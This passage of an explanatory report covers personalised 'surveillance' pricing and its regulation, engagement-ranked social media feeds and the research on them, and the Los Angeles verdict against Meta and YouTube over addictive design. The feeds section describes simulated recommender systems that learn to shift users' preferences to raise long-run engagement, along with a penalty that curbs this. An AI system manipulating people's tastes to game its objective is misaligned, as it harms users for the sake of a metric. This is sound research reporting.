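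Instacart was less convincing about who was responsible. It said that retailers set and control their own prices, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and been testing how large that charge should be. In advertising its pricing software, Eversight, Instacart had also assured retailers that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment".

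On 22 December 2025, thirteen days after the study came out, Instacart ended all item price tests. It promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store would see the same prices. Retailers may still charge different prices at different branches. Retailers and food brands may keep testing different discounts on different customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*.

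This exception matters because a discount changes what people pay. Instacart had told the researchers that packaged-goods makers that advertise on its platform "may use behavioral data" to inform their offers. Instacart therefore ended the price differences that it says did not use personal data, but kept some that may.

### Three practices that share a name

News reports often run together three practices that work differently and for which the public evidence differs a good deal.

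| Practice | How it works | Public evidence in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Price testing | The seller shows randomly chosen shoppers different prices and compares sales | Strong: volunteers documented it and Instacart confirmed it |
| Demand-based or dynamic pricing | The seller changes the price for everyone as supply and demand shift | Strong: airlines and ride-hailing companies describe it openly |
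| Personalised pricing | The seller uses data about a customer to set that customer's price | Thin for listed prices, somewhat better for discounts |

Neil Saunders, a retail analyst interviewed in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), doubts that personalised pricing is widespread among mainstream retailers but thinks it is becoming more common. The New York City Council presented its own bill as a way to act before such practices spread.

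The best-known example involves Target's app, but accounts of it conflict. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, reports that a television cost $499 on the app inside a store and $599 in the car park. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, describes a lawsuit, which Target settled for $5 million in 2022, in which the price was lower in the car park. In both accounts, the app changed its price according to the shopper's location. Smalley also describes a San Francisco reporter who changed his browser's apparent location and found that New York hotel rooms cost less for people in Phoenix. This regional pricing uses personal data but does not single anyone out.

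Other evidence is weaker. The City Council cited a whistleblower who said that a large ride-hailing company charged passengers more when their phone batteries were low, but nobody has published data confirming it. The House Oversight Committee's *Letter to FTC Ferguson* (2026) points out that several companies the committee contacted own patented technology for tracking shoppers' behaviour, demographics and purchases, but owning a patent does not show that a company uses the technology.

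The companies mostly deny the charge. Durbin (2026), in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*, quotes Delta as saying that it has never used, tested or planned individualised offers based on personal data. JetBlue and Walmart made similar denials. Target said that it does not use personal information to raise prices according to who customers are, where they live or when they shop, which does not rule out using it to lower them.

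### Estimating what a buyer will pay

A seller can see whether a shopper bought at the price on her screen, but not how much the product is worth to her. To estimate that, it has to try several prices and look for patterns in who accepts them.

Suppose a jar of coffee costs a shop $4, and the shop shows each customer a price of either $5 or $6 at random. Among customers who buy that brand every month, 90 out of 100 buy at $5 and 85 out of 100 buy at $6. Raising the price to $6 increases the profit per 100 regulars from $90 to $170. Among newcomers, 60 out of 100 buy at $5 but only 25 at $6, so the higher price reduces the profit from $60 to $50. If the shop were allowed to personalise prices, it would charge regulars $6 and newcomers $5.

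With more data, the shop can replace these two groups with a statistical model. Let *x* stand for everything the shop knows about a customer, and let *q*(*p*, *x*) be the estimated chance that she buys at price *p*. If each unit costs *c*, the shop picks the price that maximises (*p* − *c*) × *q*(*p*, *x*). As the shop adds her location, device, income bracket and past purchases to *x*, the group that shares her price shrinks, in principle to one person.

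This also shows why random tests are closer to personalised pricing than they appear in the table. Tests show how sales respond to price, and if a company joined those results to its customer records, it would have most of what it needs to personalise prices. Instacart holds both kinds of data but denies combining them to set prices.

### Ten buyers and a $4 product

Buyers sometimes lose when a seller knows what they would pay, depending on who the buyers are. In a small example, ten people each want one unit of a product that costs the seller $4 to supply. A buyer's gain is what the product is worth to her minus what she pays.

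| What the product is worth | Prices | Units sold | Seller's profit | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 to three buyers, $6 to seven | $6 for everyone | 10 | $20 | $12 |
| $10 to three buyers, $6 to seven | $10 and $6, personalised | 10 | $32 | $0 |
| $10 to five buyers, $6 to five | $10 for everyone | 5 | $30 | $0 |
| $10 to five buyers, $6 to five | $10, with a $5.50 offer to the second five | 10 | $37.50 | $2.50 |

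When only three buyers value the product at $10, the best single price is $6. Charging $10 would bring in three sales and $18 in profit, less than the $20 from selling to everyone. At $6, the three keen buyers each pay $4 less than the product is worth to them. Perfect personalisation transfers that $12 to the seller, and only the seller gains, because the same ten people get the same product.

Suppose an item costs the seller $4, and five buyers value it at $10 and another five at $6. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, it does better at $10, where five sales earn a profit of $30, than at $6, where ten sales earn $20. A personal offer of $5.50 to the second group lets five more people buy. Each of them gains 50 cents, the seller gains $7.50, and the first group still pays $10. The second group gains only because the seller charges less than the full $6, perhaps because its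 estimate of what they would pay is uncertain or because a rival sells something similar.

The best single price switches from $6 to $10 once four of the ten value the product at $10. An outsider would have trouble telling whether a real market has reached that threshold, because the seller holds the figures. In August 2026 the FTC summarised the limited economic research in a draft policy, *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). According to that summary, personalised pricing probably raises profits, helps some buyers and hurts others, and is less likely to help buyers as it becomes more sophisticated.

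Competition limits how much any seller can take from buyers, but its effect is not always simple. In a 2024 paper, the economists Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou found that buyers can be worse off when only some companies in a market can personalise prices than when all or none can. If so, a few companies with unusually good data may be more of a concern than a market where every company has such data.

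### When the data reveal urgency

In the ten-buyer example, some people paid $10 because the product was worth that much to them. But a buyer may also accept a high price because she has no alternative. A woman might be willing to pay up to $40 for a late ride home. On most nights she pays $18, because two companies compete for her fare and she can compare their prices. Tonight her phone is dying and she has time to open only one app. The ride is worth no more to her than it was yesterday, but a company that can read her battery level could charge her $40 and take the $22 she usually keeps.

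The usual defence of demand-based pricing is that raising every fare near a stadium after a match may bring out more drivers and leave the available cars to the people who want them most. Charging one rider more because their phone battery is low is unlikely to do either, so the defence doesn't cover it.

The FTC's draft gives several hypothetical examples of this kind, in which a company charges more because data indicate that a buyer cannot shop around. A hotel raises its price for a guest who seems to be travelling to a funeral. A food delivery company charges more to people who seem unable to leave home, and a ride-hailing company charges more to someone who seems to be having a medical emergency. Another ride-hailing company raises the fare for a customer who has no competitor's app on her phone.

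As with the midnight message about the boots, nobody at the company has to plan this. A low battery is one more part of *x*, and the software will raise the fare for people with low batteries if they keep accepting high fares.

Whether the result is manipulation depends on what the buyer believes. The stranded passenger reasons quite well in accepting $40, so the company is exploiting her situation more than her judgement. But if she thinks $40 is the normal fare at that hour, she lacks a fact that might have led her to borrow a phone or wait for a bus. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, wrote in 2024 that consumers "may well see personalized pricing as unfair or even manipulative", as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC releases initial findings on surveillance pricing study* reports.

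### Disclosure in New York, bans elsewhere

New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, lets most sellers personalise prices if they prominently display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued to block the law as compelled speech, and a federal judge dismissed the suit in October 2025. In January 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, asked Instacart about its compliance. According to Consumer Reports, she said Instacart had put its disclosures on a page that shoppers could reach only by clicking on fine print.

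Several states and cities have gone further. *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* lists most of the measures below. It was published by EPIC, a privacy group that campaigned for the New York bill.

| Place | Measure | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Ban covering groceries | Enacted |
| Connecticut | Ban | Enacted |
| New Jersey | Ban covering groceries, which lets shoppers sue | Enacted |
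| Seattle | Ban | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Ban online and in shops, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Passed 44–5 on 12 November; awaiting the mayor |
| New York State | Ban online and in shops, with some exceptions | Passed in June; awaiting the governor |

The city bill covers any price set wholly or partly by an algorithm that uses personal data to charge some customers more than others for the same thing. According to the NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*, it permits genuine discounts, and the version introduced in May also allowed price differences that reflect the cost of serving a customer. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the city bill's passage. Smalley reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had left the state bill unsigned for months, and that advocates fear she will use a New York procedure that lets governors amend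 bills after they pass.

California's Assembly Bill 446 began as a ban on using personal information to set prices. In 2025 a Senate committee narrowed it to grocery stores that use the information to raise prices, and its sponsor postponed it until 2026. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was still urging the state to pass a ban (Schwartz, 2026, *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*).

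At the federal level, the FTC's August draft relies on disclosure because, according to the draft, Congress has not authorised the agency to ban personalised pricing outright. The commissioners approved it 2–0 and took comments until 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). Under the draft, a seller whose customers reasonably expect a uniform price should tell them that the price is personalised, what it is based on, and what types of data were used. Sellers who don't would probably violate the FTC Act's existing prohibition on unfair or deceptive practices. The draft takes no position on whether some personalised prices are unfair even when fully disclosed.

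### The retailers' case

Business groups say bans would deprive shoppers of discounts. NetChoice (2026), which represents internet companies, told the City Council that the bill's definition would cover the everyday personalised discounts that make groceries cheaper. The Partnership for New York City's *Partnership testimony on surveillance pricing* (2026) adds that the city and state bills define their terms differently and permit different discounts. The Partnership predicts that companies facing two sets of penalties would drop all pricing that uses customer data.

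The ten-buyer example gives this argument some support, because banning the $5.50 offer in the second market would leave five people without the product. But the city bill would not necessarily ban that offer. The Council says the exemption covers "legitimate and transparent" discounts, including loyalty programmes and reductions for students and veterans. If the five people who value the product at $6 are mostly students, a student discount would reach most of them without profiling anyone. They would lose the offer only if predictions from personal data were the sole way to identify them.

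The exemption for discounts could also make the ban ineffective. A shop might list everything at $10 and use its customer data to decide who gets a $4 coupon. Anyone without a coupon would pay the same as if the shop had charged $6 and added a $4 personal surcharge. Much therefore depends on how regulators interpret "transparent". Shops could easily single out stranded or bereaved customers if a hidden score decided who got a coupon, but this would be harder if they had to publish conditions that anyone could check.

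### What a buyer can do with a label

Suppose one of the keen buyers in the first market sees a price of $10 with New York's notice beside it. She learns that an algorithm used her data, but not which data, whether the price went up or down, or that seven other people are paying $6. She can leave, but she doesn't have enough information to know whether she should. Groundwork Collaborative suggests that the notice may be more useful to researchers and enforcers, who can use it to find companies worth examining.

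The FTC's version would tell her more. If she reads that the shop based her price on an estimate of what she is willing to pay, drawn from her past purchases, she has good reason to try another shop or a private browser window, though she still would not see the $6. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports objected that consumers should not have to read detailed disclosures, according to IAPP's *FTC proposes enforcement policy on personalized pricing tools*. The draft's duty to disclose also depends on what buyers reasonably expect. If personalised prices became so common that nobody expected a uniform price, sellers could argue that they no longer had anything to disclose.

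Sellers could also disclose the price a shopper would get if they didn't use her data. This would be the most useful disclosure if it were accurate. But Instacart's ketchup had four different "original" prices, which suggests that a comparison price can easily become another sales device.

Disclosure helps least where personalised pricing does the most harm. A label works by prompting people to look elsewhere. The passenger with the dying phone may read and understand the label but still need the ride, and the company has raised her price because she can't look elsewhere. A ban protects her without requiring her to notice or do anything. It therefore seems the better protection for buyers who cannot see other people's prices, although it would also end some targeted offers that open discounts would not replace. A narrower ban on using signs of urgency would preserve more of those offers,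 but a pricing model can infer urgency from seemingly innocuous data, such as the time of day and the speed of a tap.

The study of Instacart's price tests alarmed many legislators, but the ban in the New York City bill, as worded, would not have stopped those tests if they really were random, because they would have used no personal data to choose who paid what.

Enforcement will also be hard, because an inspector looking at one screen sees only what the shopper sees. New York City will need either groups of testers like the September volunteers or access to sellers' records. The FTC sought company information on 28 October 2026, when it ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to document the data, tools and procedures they use to set prices. For companies that rely on gig workers, the orders also cover pay. James (2026) notes in *Full list of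 companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the orders are part of a study, not a finding that anyone broke the law. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to reply, so the first answers are due around mid-December.

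## Engagement-ranked feeds and what their users want

Social media feeds are mostly free, so people whom a feed serves badly lose time, and sometimes peace of mind, rather than money. This loss is harder to see. The Instacart volunteers could compare what they were charged for eggs, but nobody can check how her evening would have gone if her feed had shown her other posts. Platforms mostly deal with this by treating the time people spend as evidence of what they want. Researchers have tested that assumption in several ways and found it only partly true.

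### One pass through a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so we can follow the process with real numbers. X draws candidate posts from the accounts a user follows and from a search for posts by strangers. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about a recent version of the code, puts the total at a few thousand candidates per request. For each candidate, a model estimates the chances of about sixty responses, from liking the post to reporting it. The post's score is the usual weighted sum:

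score = *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + *w*₃*P*₃ + …

Here each *P* is the predicted chance of a response and each *w* is the weight X gives that response. JOPR found a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The table applies those weights to two posts with invented probabilities.

| Response | Weight | Recipe: chance and points | Political jibe: chance and points |
|---|---|---|---|
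| Like | 0.5 | 10%, 0.050 | 4%, 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1%, 0.050 | 4%, 0.200 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01%, −0.023 | 0.03%, −0.070 |
| Score | | 0.077 | 0.150 |

The jibe ranks higher than the recipe, although the user is less likely to like the jibe and three times as likely to report it. If X cut the weight on replies from 5 to 2, the recipe would rank higher.

The software then multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75 and marks down an author's second and later posts, so that one account can't fill the screen. It selects 50 posts and shows 35. The user's reactions to them affect the next search for candidates and, once engineers retrain the model, its predictions. If she answers the jibe angrily, the model will probably predict more replies to similar posts, and those posts will move up her feed.

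Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the posts in their feeds in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their values fairly well, but posts that the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with those values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

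The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely conceded that they did. He said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", and that boosting it 15-fold for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. JOPR describes a smaller change, which raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow each other. Outsiders can't confirm the effect from the code, because it doesn't show what appeared in anyone's feed. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports a broader complaint from researchers about an earlier release.

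### An impulsive side and a reflective side

Even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness could serve them badly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how with the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in front of her, so the host refills the bowl. She may love chips, or she may have been hoping that someone would take them away. The paper models a user as having an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a reflective side, which looks ahead and weighs the time spent.

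The difficulty appears in a simplified model where each item has a chance *p* of pulling the user straight on to the next one, and otherwise she stops. Her sessions then average 1/(1 − *p*) items, and each item takes 2 units of her time that she could have used for something else.

- On a science feed, *p* is 0.5 and each item is worth 3 to her. She watches two items and gains 1 from each, for a net gain of 2.
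- On a gossip feed, *p* is 0.9 and each item is worth 1. She watches ten items and loses 1 on each, for a net loss of 10.

Her gossip sessions are five times as long, so a company that judged by session length would give her more gossip.

The full model adds a point at which the reflective side has had enough. Items after that point are worth nothing to her, but the impulsive side may keep her watching. Let *v* be the average value of an item she still wants, *W* the time cost of each item, and *q* the chance after each item that she wants another. Then, on average:

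net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the items she wanted, and the rest covers those she watched on impulse afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that she can predict how a visit will go on average and stays away if she expects it to leave her worse off. The table uses *v* = 3, *W* = 2 and *q* = 0.8, so she wants five items per visit.

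| Pull of the next item (*p*) | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 3, if she came | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

As the company makes its feed harder to put down, sessions lengthen by almost half, and then the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". The company could also have reached a session length of 7.3 by showing items that held her interest for longer, without any pull on her impulsive side. Her net benefit would then have been 7.3 instead of 0.3. An A/B test that measures only session length would give the same result in both cases.

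Content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable, so making a feed more gripping may help users up to a point and harm them beyond it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users after a session how happy they are with the time they spent. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the feed probably offers good material that people can't easily leave. A company can also count visitors, since longer sessions and fewer visitors together are a bad sign.

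The model assumes that people's reflective preferences should take priority over their impulses. That seems right for a guest who hopes the host will hide the chips, but people can also be too strict with themselves. Someone who says she should watch less gossip may be repeating what she thinks respectable people say.

### Which tweets people say they want

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with what 806 American users said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers used Twitter's data interface to collect the ten latest tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.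 The table gives differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary.

| What participants rated | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
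| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The comparison with followed accounts matters because an angry feed might only reflect a user's choice to follow angry people. The algorithm selected angrier tweets than the followed accounts alone would have supplied, and it selected political tweets that readers wanted less. Across all topics, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, which is a fair point in favor of engagement ranking. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform, so the extra time came with only a small improvement in how much people said they wanted the tweets they saw.

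The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. The audit also recorded reactions to single tweets, which may not last.

### Self-control and the cost of quitting alone

If people watch more than they want to, some should be willing to restrain themselves in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let participants in an experiment limit their own future screen time, and many set limits that reduced their use substantially. Participants who were temporarily paid to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that the use is partly a habit. The economists fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

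That figure is the model's estimate of how far use would fall if self-control problems disappeared, so it depends on how the model defines them. It also doesn't show whether users are worse off overall. In the example above, a user who didn't want a third of what she watched would break even if each wanted item were worth 3 to her, but would gain 5 per visit if each were worth 4. After cutting back, participants reported that they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate, according to SIEPR's *Hooked on your smartphone?*.

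Allcott and colleagues also found signs that people are only partly aware of their self-control problems. This weakens the assumption that users foresee a bad session and stay away. Someone who underestimates how much the next item will tempt her may keep visiting a feed that does her more harm than good.

Others may stay because their friends do. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with real incentives on college students who used TikTok and Instagram. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, the platforms made the students better off. The result turned negative once the researchers counted the harm that the platforms do to people who don't use them. In a 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues gave social exclusion as an example of such harm.

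An invented example shows how both results can be true. A student rates her life at 8 out of 10 when she and her friends all use TikTok, 3 when she alone has left, and 10 when none of them uses it. Offered money to quit alone, she would want enough to make up for losing five points, so TikTok appears to be worth a lot to her. But she would be two points better off if it didn't exist. Her choice to keep using it is rational, so better self-control wouldn't help. Students' social lives may be unusually tied to these apps, so the result may not hold for older users.

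Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 and 2022 in which people who stopped using social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. But a volunteer who leaves while her friends stay may lose touch with some of them, so her experience is a poor guide to what would happen if they all left together.

### Feeds that change their users

In the examples so far, the user's tastes stay the same whatever the feed shows her. But a system trained on long-run engagement can gain by changing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a varied feed gets 50 clicks a week from a user. A feed that pushes a single topic gets only 30 a week at first, but after two weeks her interests have narrowed and she clicks 80 times a week. The varied feed is ahead by 100 clicks to 60 after two weeks, but behind by 500 to 700 after ten. Software trained to maximise the ten-week total would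 settle on the single-topic feed.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking for this before a company releases a new ranking system. Their method has three steps:

1. They train a model on records of what a platform showed people and what they chose. The model infers each person's tastes from her choices and learns how those tastes tend to move.
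2. They use the model to simulate how the same people's tastes would develop under the new system.
3. They compare the result with two "safe" reference points, which are the tastes people started with and the tastes they would have developed with a feed of randomly chosen items.

The comparison can also become part of the training target. Instead of rewarding only the engagement that items get from the user as she now is, training also rewards the engagement they would have got from her under each set of safe tastes. The system then earns less for items that appeal only to the person it has turned her into. Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users and obtained these scores, in arbitrary units:

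| Training | Engagement by current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, long-run training produced the most engagement, but what users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original tastes. With the penalty, the value was positive, but engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company that sells advertising would probably disagree. The penalty would also count against a feed that got someone interested in astronomy, because it applies to any change in taste that isn't listed as acceptable.

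All the users in these tests were simulated. The researchers gave them tastes that could drift towards points where their choices became more predictable, so that a system planning ahead would have a reason to push them there. The results therefore show that such a system can learn to change tastes, and that a penalty can restrain it, but not that any platform's system is changing its users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

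### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Field experiments can show whether real feeds change people. In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The final sample had 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

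Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 11.7% followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on their views. Neither switch detectably changed party allegiance, hostility between the parties or wellbeing.

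Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by whom people follow. The algorithm promotes activist accounts, some users follow them, and posts from those accounts still fill the chronological feed after the algorithm is switched off. This is good evidence that a feed can have a lasting effect on a user's own settings. The study didn't test why the algorithm favoured conservative posts, so it isn't evidence that X's software shifted opinions because conservatives engage more. The people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were also an unusual minority, and may have reacted differently from everyone else.

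A large study conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election also found that moving Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on their political attitudes, though it lowered engagement. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that this finding can be reconciled with worries about ranking, because an algorithm may already have influenced users' attitudes before researchers turn it off. The null result would be equally expected if ranking had only tiny effects to begin with.

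Surveys of individuals may also miss changes in the wider conversation. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that under a chronological feed, engagement would have fallen but been spread more evenly across the leading accounts that people already retweeted, and that the debate as a whole would have been less segregated.

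### Ranking by other measures

The obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this with the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated, keeping the ten they most wanted. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feeds became much less hostile without increasing the share from the reader's own side. A platform might do better because it could choose from far more than twenty posts, but it would have survey answers for very few of them.

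Asking users about values instead of single posts could reduce the number of questions. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let participants configure feeds by the values they wanted posts to express, and found no correlation between the resulting order and the engagement order. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also distinguished between posts that draw engagement and posts that belong at the top of an ideal feed. They cared about the balance of the whole feed, which a like on a single post can't show. Epstein warned in his interview with 404 Media that value-based feeds could become "value echo chambers".

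*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest trial of alternatives to engagement ranking, had a social aim. It used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted constructive posts or posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from reliable sources.

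On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the effect is small but not trivial. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X, which suggests companies could make such changes without losing much business. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their wellbeing did not measurably change.

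These participants had agreed to join an experiment, but a company that quietly re-ranked everyone's posts to make them less partisan would be influencing people towards an aim they hadn't chosen, however worthy. Telling users about the change and letting them opt out would answer much of that objection.

### Controls and stopping points

Many platforms already offer some control, but people have to find it and use it. Everyone in Gauthier and colleagues' study had access to X's chronological tab, yet three-quarters were using the default feed when the study began. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that a "not interested" button can teach the system what to leave out, but argues that more explicit and intuitive controls would be better. "Not interested" buttons also work one post at a time, and by the time a user presses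 one, she may already have spent longer on the feed than she meant to.

Limits that people set in advance have better evidence behind them, because Allcott and colleagues found that such limits substantially reduced use. They also let each person decide how much is too much, which avoids most of the paternalism of a limit chosen by a regulator. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief based on the same research, urges policymakers to consider measures that help people act on their own long-run preferences.

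Pauses and page ends are meant to help users stop when their impulsive side has taken over. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove them, and both features figure in the lawsuits against social media companies. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a suggested break barely inconveniences someone who still wants to watch and gives everyone else a chance to leave. If breaks lowered *p* from 0.7 to 0.5 in the earlier example and changed nothing else, sessions would shorten from 7.3 items to 6, while the user's net benefit would rise from 0.3 to 3. She would watch 18% less per visit, but the company would keep a customer who had been close to quitting. This is a theoretical prediction, and real breaks might simply annoy people, or people might come to dismiss them without thinking.

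Turning off autoplay may also achieve less than it seems to. If the user then sees ten thumbnails, and each has a 10% chance of appealing to her impulsive side, the chance that at least one does is 65%. A useful stopping point would therefore need to show few thumbnails, if any.

None of these tools would free the student who stays on TikTok because her friends are there. She can set a daily limit of twenty minutes and keep to it, but she will still miss whatever they arrange the rest of the day. To escape the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, she would need her friends to cut back too.

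## The legal cases over addictive design at Meta, YouTube and TikTok

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury had to decide a 20-year-old woman's lawsuit against Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube. Court papers call her K.G.M., and her lawyers call her Kaley. The suit was over addictive design, meaning features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications that critics say encourage compulsive use. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which both settled before the trial. Her case was a bellwether, a test case that shows the parties in similar lawsuits, about 2,000 in this instance, how a jury may react.

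### Kaley's case and the defence

Kaley began watching YouTube at six. She joined Instagram at nine, according to *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), or at 11, according to *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (Michigan Public, 2026). Both ages are below Instagram's minimum of 13. She testified that she was on social media "all day long", withdrew from friends and family, and ran to the school bathroom to count the likes on her posts. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

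Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* lists the features the plaintiff blamed: infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters. Most of these keep users watching or bring them back, but the filters showed her an altered version of her face that she could compare with her real one.

Her lawyers also showed the jury Meta's internal documents. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Another, according to Michigan Public, showed that Instagram was four times as likely as rival apps to retain users aged 11. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the jury that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. Self-control problems may be one reason. Allcott and colleagues found signs that people are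 only partly aware of theirs, and an 11-year-old is unlikely to be more aware than an adult.

The companies mainly disputed what had caused Kaley's troubles. Meta's lawyers pointed to medical records indicating emotional and physical abuse at home, and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was closer to television than to social media and that Kaley had used it less as she grew older. By its figures, she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos.

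The figure for Shorts is good evidence that the feed did her little harm. But Shorts launched in 2020, when she was about 14, so the figure doesn't show whether autoplay harmed her earlier in childhood. The therapists' silence could mean either that social media mattered little or that nobody asked about it.

### What the jury found

Kaley had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm, which in California means a contribution that was more than remote or trivial. The platforms did not have to be the only cause of her illness, or even the main one, so an abusive home and a compulsive Instagram habit could both meet the test.

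The jurors deliberated for nine days and answered yes to all seven questions on both Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). They found that each company:

- was negligent in designing or operating its platform, and that this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.;
- knew or should have known that the platform was likely to be dangerous to minors using it in a foreseeable way, and that users would not realise the danger;
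- failed to give an adequate warning that a reasonable company would have given, and that this too was a substantial factor in her harm.

The jury split 10–2 on the negligence questions, according to the Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict*. California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case.

Some summaries of the verdict go further than the forms. Hollingsworth LLP, a law firm, writes that the jury found the companies knew their design choices were likely dangerous, but the jurors' answer also covers a company that should have known and didn't. The jurors also didn't have to say which features were to blame, or whether Kaley was addicted in a medical sense. On a third form, *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, they found "malice, oppression, or fraud" by both companies. This finding required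 clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for negligence, and it allowed punitive damages.

| | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (70%) | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| YouTube (30%) | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
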